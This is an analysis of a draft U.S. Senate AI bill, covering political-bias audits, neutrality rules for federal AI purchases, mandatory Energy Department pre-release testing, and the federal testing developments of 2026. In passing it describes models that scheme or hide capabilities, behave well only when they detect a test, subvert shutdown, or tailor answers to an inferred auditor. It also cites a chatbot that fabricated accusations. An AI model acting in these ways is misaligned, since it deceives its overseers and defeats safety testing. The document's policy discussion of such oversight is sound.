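Titles VIII and XVI respond to the complaint that AI systems treat people on the right unfairly. Title VIII covers private companies' systems, and Title XVI covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Title XVI is based on the "woke AI" order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, which is separate from the December order on state AI laws.

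### Yearly audits of high-risk systems

Section 801 of the draft U.S. Senate bill covers AI systems that pose "a significant risk to health, safety, rights, or economic security" because of the setting in which people use them. It mentions education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves the FTC to decide which systems qualify. Software that screens job applicants or grades exams would probably qualify, but a general chatbot that people ask about politics probably would not.

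The "provider" of a high-risk system would have to have an independent auditor check it each year for "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access, then report the results to the FTC within 180 days after the audit is completed. A provider that used all the time available might not send its first report until about two years after enactment.

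The draft doesn't define "provider", so the duty could fall on the company that built a hiring tool or on the employer that uses it. It also doesn't define "viewpoint discrimination", a term from First Amendment law for a government favoring or punishing opinions. Private organizations may lawfully do this, as a magazine does when it rejects an article it disagrees with.

Title VIII also doesn't forbid the discrimination that auditors must look for. A company could commission an honest audit, send the FTC a report of severe bias and change nothing. The FTC might then call the bias an unfair practice under its existing powers, but it would have to prove substantial harm to consumers. The public might never learn of the bias, because the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. The penalties are for skipping an audit, withholding information from the auditor or failing to report.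 A knowing violation could cost more than $50,000. Title VIII gives states and individuals no right to sue.

The ethics training requirement would apply to many more organizations. Every "covered entity" would have to train all its personnel each year, using a curriculum set by the FTC. If the FTC adopted the draft's suggested revenue threshold, a large supermarket chain that used AI to forecast demand would have to teach its cashiers about the ethics of high-risk AI, even if it had no high-risk system.

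The December outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office proposed audits for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". The March draft omits the usual protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability, and keeps only politics, despite its broader heading, "Bias Mitigation and Equity". An auditor who noticed that a hiring tool rejected older women would have no duty under Title VIII to report it. Civil rights law would still forbid that discrimination, but it doesn't generally require yearly audits. Title VIII would require audits for political discrimination, which federal law generally allows private employers to practice.

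### A hiring tool that never sees party membership

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank applicants for office jobs. The applications don't mention political parties, but they do list addresses, colleges and volunteer work, all of which can correlate with politics. The tool ranks graduates of small religious colleges low, and most of those graduates are Republicans. As a result, the employer interviews 30% of the Democrats who apply and 20% of the Republicans.

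The employer would argue that the tool can't discriminate "based on" information it doesn't have. A rejected Republican would point to the results. For race and sex, federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign, and here the ratio is only two-thirds. But in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results alone, and the December order criticizes state anti-bias laws that take the same approach. Using this test to protect Republicans would be odd when the administration discourages it for women and Black applicants.

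To calculate those percentages, the auditor would also need to know each applicant's party. Many states don't register voters by party, and asking applicants would create a record that employers are better off without. The auditor could instead submit pairs of invented applications, identical except that one lists the College Republicans and the other the College Democrats. This would catch a tool that reacts to obvious political signals but miss one that ranks religious colleges low. Title VIII calls for a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. It doesn't specify whether the auditor needs that confidence about the percentages or about the results of the paired applications.

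### What agencies could buy under Title XVI

Title XVI follows the July order closely. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under Title XVI, an agency could buy a large language model only if its developer followed these principles, which the draft splits into seven parts:

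- **Truth:** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Neutrality:** The model must be ideologically neutral and nonpartisan. It must not manipulate answers in favor of a dogma "such as diversity, equity, and inclusion", and developers must not intentionally build in certain partisan judgments.

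The last part contains a drafting error. The July order allows a built-in judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it. Title XVI applies that condition to the model's output rather than to the judgment, and prohibits built-in judgments only in output that "is not prompted or otherwise readily available to the end user". Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a prompt, so the prohibition would cover almost nothing if officials read it literally. They would probably follow the order's meaning instead.

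Within 120 days of enactment, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have to issue guidance that lets vendors satisfy the neutrality requirements by disclosing any ideological judgments. A vendor could do this, for example, by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A model with a political slant could qualify if its vendor disclosed the slant. This is a practical compromise because an agency can check a disclosure more easily than it can prove neutrality. But a vendor can disclose only the slant it knows about, and a system prompt won't show what a model learned from its training data.

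New contracts would have to require compliance with the principles. If a vendor broke the terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for "decommissioning costs", which the draft doesn't define. These would presumably cover removing the model and recovering the agency's data, but it is less clear whether they would cover the price of a replacement. Agencies would revise existing contracts only where practicable, and OMB would make exceptions for national security systems.

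A statute would be harder to undo than the July order, which any president can revoke alone. But the president's budget office would still write the guidance, and the text gives diversity, equity and inclusion only as an example of a dogma, so a later administration could apply the term to opposition to vaccines.

### How agencies have applied the July order

On 11 December 2025, the same day as the order on state AI laws, OMB issued its guidance on the July order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance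 expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. Contractors that failed to comply could have owed all reasonable decommissioning costs. A revised draft in June kept the principles but limited contractors' liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

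*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies still objected to "unbiased AI principles" as too vague. A contractors' coalition told GSA that companies supplying someone else's model generally can't "guarantee model neutrality".

GSA mostly gave way in the final clause, which drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and nearly all mention of the principles, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when it answers factual questions. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of contracts in November and begin formal rulemaking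 later, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Title XVI would be stricter than this clause because it would require the model to comply, not just the contractor to try. GSA would probably have to restore much of what it removed. It might also have to lift its limit on what a contractor owes for decommissioning, which is 25% of the value of the affected order. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok for $0.42 per agency. On an order at that price, xAI would owe at most about 10 cents, and the government would pay the rest.

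Hickok mainly criticizes the guidance for letting vendors test their own models and largely sparing existing contracts. Her group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined others in telling OMB that Grok violates the July order. They cited outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll. She writes that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. The versions sold to agencies may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders can't check. Title XVI would not fix these problems, since it doesn't require independent testing and gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

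### Measuring political slant

Many researchers start with questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports how eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families scored on the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers used 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. On average, most of the models scored on the libertarian left. But the scores shifted significantly with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format, so two honest auditors could reach different results for the same model.

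Other tests examine what models write. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some against it, and some were meant to be neutral. For each model, language and topic, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart, then used it to see which side the neutral passages resembled more. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. An agency that tested a model only in English could therefore miss a slant in its answers to Spanish speakers.

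In a separate analysis, Amayuelas and colleagues rated 14.5% of the paired arguments as uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models leaned in the same direction. This is a problem for a purchasing rule because an agency that rejected one model for its slant might find the same slant in the next one.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes models predict with the votes parties cast. Real votes are a firmer reference point than questionnaire statements, but the center of one country's parliament may be well to the left or right of another's.

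AI companies run their own tests too. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure isn't directly comparable to 14.5% because it counts all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics. A month later Anthropic gave models pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides. It rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Both companies used their own models as graders, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

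A model may also infer who is testing it and tailor its answers to that person's presumed views, according to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a paper cited in *Poli-Bias* (2026). If this is right, a model could look more left-wing to an auditor it identifies as a liberal academic than to a conservative user.

These tests can compare models under the same conditions and catch large differences between them, but they can't establish perfect neutrality because each uses a different definition of the political middle. A comparison may be all an agency needs to choose between two products. A law that punished companies for missing a neutral score would need much more than that. Title VIII is easier to defend because it sets no such score.

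### A factual question with a partisan answer

Suppose someone asks a government chatbot who won the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won, but many Republicans, including President Trump, dispute it. An answer that gave both views equal weight would be misleading, though it might seem nonpartisan. Title XVI doesn't rank its principles, but the best reading is that neutrality never requires a false answer. The chatbot also wouldn't need to express uncertainty, since the reliable information about the result is neither incomplete nor contradictory.

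A vendor might still hesitate to let its model give the correct answer, because the president disputes that answer and officials at the agency buying the model would decide whether it was neutral. The vendor could protect itself by making the model vague about any fact that powerful people dislike.

Tests of even-handedness also work less well on such questions. If a model writes a stronger case that people are warming the climate than that they aren't, a grader may call the pair uneven, even though the evidence is uneven too. The 14.5% figure alone is therefore not enough to separate political slant from a model's accurate sense of which side has the better evidence. The problem is smaller for questions that depend mostly on values, such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

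Title VIII handles this worse than Title XVI because it has no truthfulness principle. Suppose a school uses AI to grade essays, and the AI marks down a student for writing that Trump won the 2020 election. The student's parents might call this viewpoint discrimination, even though the company would say the AI was correcting an error. A cautious company might set the software to accept any false claim popular with one of the parties. Blackburn could prevent that by stating in Title VIII that accurate treatment of facts is not discrimination.

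### Blackburn's complaint against Google

The December outline justified the audits by citing a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". Blackburn's best-known evidence is a case involving herself, which she described in a letter to Google's chief executive on 30 October (Blackburn, 2025). When someone asked the company's Gemma model whether she had been accused of rape, it fabricated an accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, with links to news articles that didn't exist. No one had ever made such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma's output had also included false claims that the activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him.

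Google replied that Gemma was a tool for developers, Fortune (2025) reported. It removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but left it available to developers through other channels, according to Outlook Business. In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn pointed out that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent accusations when asked the same question. She concluded that the harm came from Google's choices, not from an unavoidable flaw in the technology.

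That is a good argument that Google could have released a safer model, but it is weak evidence of political bias. Language models invent facts about people of every political persuasion, and asking whether someone has been accused of rape invites a false story. To show bias, someone would need to ask the same question about many politicians from both parties and compare the results. Her point about Gemini counts slightly against her broader claim, since a company that wanted to smear conservatives would probably do so in its most widely used model.

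The July order gives better examples of deliberate design, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Google's Gemini did this in 2024, and after complaints Google stopped it from generating images of people for a time. The developers had tried to make the images more diverse, which made them less accurate. The libertarian-left average on the Political Compass Test also gives conservatives some reason for suspicion, although a model can lean left on a questionnaire without treating conservative users worse.

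Neither title would have done much to address Blackburn's own complaint, because Gemma was probably not a high-risk system and Title XVI applies only to what agencies buy. The liability rules in Title VII are more relevant, though a senator suing over a false statement would still face the constitutional limits on defamation claims by public figures.

### Judging speech and choosing what to buy

Critics can object that both titles let the government judge which opinions are acceptable. The objection is strongest where Title VIII covers systems that produce text, such as a tutoring chatbot. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, which courts have not settled, its developer has a right to favor some views over others. Having to report on that choice to a federal agency every year could pressure the developer even without a penalty for bias. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California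 law probably violated the First Amendment because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The objection is weaker for a hiring tool, because ranking applicants is closer to conduct than to speech.

The draft is also in tension with the administration's position. The July order advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and the White House framework asks Congress to bar officials from pressuring AI companies over content. Blackburn first raised her complaint against Google at a hearing on how officials had pressured technology companies into silencing Americans. The next day she told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it. She could fairly answer that false accusations of crime are defamation, not political opinion.

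For Title XVI, the government can make the stronger argument that a buyer may decide what it wants. An agency that needs accurate summaries of medical research doesn't have to buy a model that distorts them, and the vendor remains free to sell that model to everyone else. The Supreme Court has generally let the government choose which messages to pay for. But in 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt its views on prostitution as their own, because the requirement controlled their speech outside the funded program.

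The buyer's argument therefore depends on whether a vendor can keep its government product separate. OMB's guidance helps because it lets agencies consider controls a vendor adds for a particular customer, such as extra instructions to its ordinary model. Title XVI is less clear because it requires a model "developed in accordance with" the principles. If that phrase refers to the underlying model, a company that can afford to train only one would have to choose between federal contracts and its own judgment about what to offer the public.

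## Federal testing of advanced AI before deployment

Title VI would require developers of the most computing-intensive AI systems to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. It concerns dangers such as AI that escapes its operators' control. It would apply no matter who buys the systems, whereas Title XVI would affect only the language models that federal agencies buy.

### Systems and developers that Title VI covers

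Section 601 of the bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government.

A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it knows what the model can do. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and someone could distill a covered model into a smaller one that falls below it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Congress can already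 change a definition by passing a law, so this clause gives the secretary very little power.

Title VI, like Title VII, defines a developer to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a system. It also includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so its duties can begin before training does. Title VI has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or open models. A medical school that downloaded an open model above the threshold, retrained it heavily and offered it to patients online would be a developer.

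"Deploy" means giving anyone access to the system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing a model's weights. But the definition covers only actions by a developer. A cloud company that hosted an unmodified Chinese model could argue that it is not a developer, although the government might answer that the company "owns" its copy. If the company won that argument and the Chinese developer ignored the program, Americans could use a model that the Energy Department had never tested.

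### What developers must hand over

Section 602 would require each developer to participate in the program and to give the Energy Department whatever it requests and needs to run the program. The request may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the interface or other software that runs it
- details of its training and architecture

The weights are the most sensitive item and probably the most useful. Testers with ordinary access can only type requests and read the answers. With the weights, they can retrain the model to find out what it can do without its safeguards, or study its internal activity while it works. Access to the weights is especially important for testing a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

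No one could deploy an advanced system without meeting these two duties. Violators, whether the medical school or Google, would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the draft sets no maximum. It doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who would impose it.

Companies would also have to comply for models they had already released, because continuing to "provide access" to a model after the starting date would count as deployment. The program would expire seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on deployment has no expiry date, so a literal reading would require developers to participate in a program that no longer existed. A court would probably decide that the duty ends with the program, but adding a sentence to the draft would settle the question.

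### The tests and the risks they look for

Section 603 gives the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its tests would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The draft lists these kinds:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy of the US government will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
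- a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, which means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
- an attempt at any of these

The tests must be at least as demanding as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that the department expects in the real world. They must include attacks by red teams, groups of experts who pose as skilled criminals or hostile states. Outside assessors would also examine the systems where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures, and the program would recommend ways to contain the dangers.

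The definition of loss of control is broad. It covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes an assistant that writes three paragraphs when its user asked for one. Only the last item in the definition mentions harm to humanity. The department would have to rank incidents by seriousness to keep its estimates from mixing everyday mistakes with attempts to escape control.

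Laboratory tests are also poorly suited to assessing AI's effects on labor markets. Red teams can find out whether a model helps someone attack a water plant, but its effect on employment depends on how thousands of companies use it.

Much of the testing would be classified. Classification would keep dangerous material, such as a prompt that produces a working weapon design, away from people who might use it. It would also make the results hard for outsiders to check, and Title VI doesn't require the department to publish even a summary.

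### The plan for Congress and the mention of nationalization

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, then update it every year. The plan must analyze the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It must also propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding needed for permanent oversight. If the duty to participate began on the Act's default date, 180 days after enactment, the first plan would be based on about six months of testing.

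One of the program's required tasks is to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization means government ownership of a private company or its assets. The plan's required contents don't mention nationalization, but they include options for government oversight in "scenarios of imminent concern", so the secretary could include it there too.

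The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to have all three characteristics.

Title VI would have officials study nationalization as an option, but it would not authorize the government to take over an AI company. That would take another law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay for what it took.

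### Would this be a license?

Title VI's ban on deployment depends only on whether the developer has participated and supplied the requested materials. It gives the Energy Department no licensing power comparable to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a new medicine off the market if the evidence for it is poor.

Under Title VI, a company that hands over its code and weights and cooperates with every test could release its model the day after the department recommends keeping it offline. This would be true even if the red team found that the model could guide an amateur through an attack on a regional power grid. The report of that finding might later help people harmed by an attack to sue under Title VII, since it would show that the company could foresee the danger. But they would first have to obtain the report, which might be classified.

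It is less clear whether a developer may deploy a model before the tests are finished. The draft doesn't define "participate", and it sets no deadline for the tests or the report. A developer could argue that it participates by enrolling and answering requests, while the department could argue that releasing a model during testing ends participation. The department could also keep asking for more material, and the company could not lawfully deploy until it had supplied everything "necessary" for the program. An official who wanted to delay a release could use this power much like the power to withhold a license, at least until the company persuaded a court to intervene.

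Title VI is therefore best described as compulsory testing with some power to delay. It could also lead to licensing later, because the plan must recommend licensing requirements, which Congress would have to enact.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Title VI closely resembles a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators behind several other proposals in the draft, though it names no earlier bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on 29 September 2025, would also require the Secretary of Energy to create an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program". Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the same 90-day deadline and minimum fine. It shows no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

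Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presented the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks of AI, although the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China. Blackburn later included much the same program in her draft.

Title VI is less like a license than news coverage of the proposal suggested. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", but Title VI contains no such criteria. The description in the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) fits Title VI better. It emphasizes transparency and says developers would have to submit product information before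 deployment.

The two senators' 2023 framework, released by the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also have audited applicants. Title VI keeps the testing but does not create a license, though the Energy Department could recommend one.

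### CAISI's voluntary work in Titles IX and X

The government already tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The arrangement began under the Biden administration.

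Title IX would write CAISI into law, so a future president could not abolish it without Congress. The title's first subtitle, whose heading begins with "Voluntary", covers standards, measurements, evaluation tools and testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. Other sections cover cooperation with foreign governments, research security and the hiring of technical experts. Declining to work with CAISI would not subject a company to Title VI's ban on deployment.

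Title X would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version in 2024. Academic researchers can rarely afford enough computing power to study large models closely. The pool could help more people outside AI companies learn to evaluate AI, but it would not give them access to the models in the Energy Department's classified program.

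### Two testers and no new money

Titles VI and IX come from different bills, and the draft doesn't combine them well. CAISI would test models only if developers agreed, while the Energy Department's tests would be mandatory, and both agencies might test the same model in the same month. Title IX has sections on coordination between agencies, but Title VI never mentions CAISI. Developers could have to answer two sets of requests while the two agencies competed for the same few experts.

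Supporters have a reasonable case for using the Energy Department, whose national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and have decades of experience with classified nuclear work. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which the think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers too small to assess models systematically. These are reasons to give the department a role, but they don't explain why the two programs should run separately. A single point of contact for developers would remove much of the duplication.

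Title VI provides no money for its program. The program could still go ahead, because Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another, and the department could reassign some staff. But testing systems of this size requires expensive computing, and the people who can do it well could earn far more at an AI company.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The institute concludes that such a rule constrains developers only to the extent that the center has the capacity to test their models. Title VI has no deadline, so the effect of a staff shortage would depend on what counts as participating. If companies only have to answer requests, an overworked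 department would let models through with little testing. If they have to complete the tests, they would have to wait their turn to be tested.

The institute also points out that only about five companies are at the frontier, and that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. These points favor Title VI's basic design, provided Congress funds it.

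### Theft of weights and the taking of property

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training and can remove its safeguards. Title VI lets the government collect weights from every leading developer but contains no rules for protecting them. A single site storing these weights could become one of the world's most valuable targets for foreign spies.

The Energy Department could be hacked despite its long experience guarding nuclear secrets and the existing law that makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without authority. The department could reduce this risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, but the draft, which requires developers to "provide" materials to the secretary, doesn't make this the default. Blackburn could add a rule that model weights stay with the developer unless testing there is impossible.

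Developers might also sue under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. Title VI offers no payment for the materials. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to how the government used and disclosed the research it had to submit before selling its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing that the law allowed such use and disclosure, but said there could be one where the law had promised confidentiality.

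That case favors the government as long as it uses the weights only for safety tests, because the developer keeps its model and can still sell it. Developers would cite a 2015 ruling that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it demanded. In that ruling, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. But unlike the growers, who lost their raisins, a developer would keep its weights and lose only exclusive possession of them.

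The developer would have a much stronger case in court if officials used its weights to build a government model or passed them to a competitor. Title VI lets the department request only what the program needs, but it doesn't expressly limit how that material is used later. A clause limiting later use would protect companies and strengthen the government's legal position.

### How federal testing changed during 2026

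When Blackburn released her draft in March, federal testing was voluntary. It was still officially voluntary in December, but by then the government had shown it could keep a model off the market.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that let companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De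 Facto Licensing System*.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a license that Congress never approved. The Anthropic case supports this, since the government showed it was willing to pull a model from the market. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused. Outsiders also can't tell what standard the models had to meet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework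 in August but has not released it.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

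In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies would choose their own auditors, whereas Title VI would put a federal department in charge.

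CAISI has become less independent. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Title IX could make the center's existence more secure, but putting it in statute would not by itself keep the White House from directing its work.

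Compared with this practice, Title VI would make testing compulsory and give it a public legal basis. The Commerce Department could still use export controls as it did in June, so a company could satisfy the Energy Department and even so have to withdraw its model.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

By December 2026 members of Congress were proposing much stronger rules. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and followed it with a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the two with a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts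 Democrat. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, not the Energy Department.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the March draft | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Only if the developer fails to participate or supply materials |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
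| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, its main contribution would be replacing private negotiations with rules that companies could read in advance.

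The SAFE AI Act would go further by testing models before companies use them internally. Title VI's ban doesn't apply to internal use, which isn't deployment, so a company could let an advanced model write its code and run its experiments for months without triggering it. The Energy Department could still request the model's weights during that time, but Title VI doesn't clearly require the company to tell the department that the model exists. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to require independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, citing incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier supported Blackburn's draft, which meets that request only for external deployment.

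Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let the government ban fully automated AI development. Title VI would require the Energy Department to study automated AI development and report to Congress, but would not give the department any power to restrain it.

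*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. None of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws. Blackburn's December outline, by contrast, paired federal testing with a plan to override state laws on catastrophic risk, though that plan has since been dropped.

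Title VI does have the advantage of speed, since its duties would probably begin 180 days after enactment, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The exception is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a dangerous model, which would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem.

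## Reports on AI job losses and the cost of data centers

Title VI would have the Energy Department test AI systems for harm to labor markets. Title II provides for collecting information about jobs from employers. Title XI concerns the demand that data centers place on the power grid.

### What employers would have to report

Under the bill text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Title II would at first apply to companies listed on a stock exchange, whatever their size, and to federal agencies. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to give the Labor Department four numbers for their US operations:

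- employees they laid off, and contractors whose contracts they ended or did not renew, because AI had taken over the work
- employees and contractors they took on because of AI
- jobs that someone held during the quarter and that they decided not to fill because of AI
- employees and contractors they retrained because of AI

In each case, it is enough that AI was the reason "in whole or in part". The department could also require other information.

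The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the department, would have to publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. For January to March, employers would report by 30 April and the bureau would publish by 30 May. Twice a year, the bureau would also analyze AI's net effect on jobs. The draft has confidentiality rules for private companies but none for listed ones, so the public might see each listed company's figures. The draft lets the department collect the figures through an existing survey, but publishing them by company would conflict with the bureau's usual promise to keep survey answers confidential.

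Within 180 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules specifying which private companies must also report, based on factors such as workforce, revenue and industry. Without reports from private companies, the figures would leave out most large law and accounting firms, which do much of the paperwork that AI can now do.

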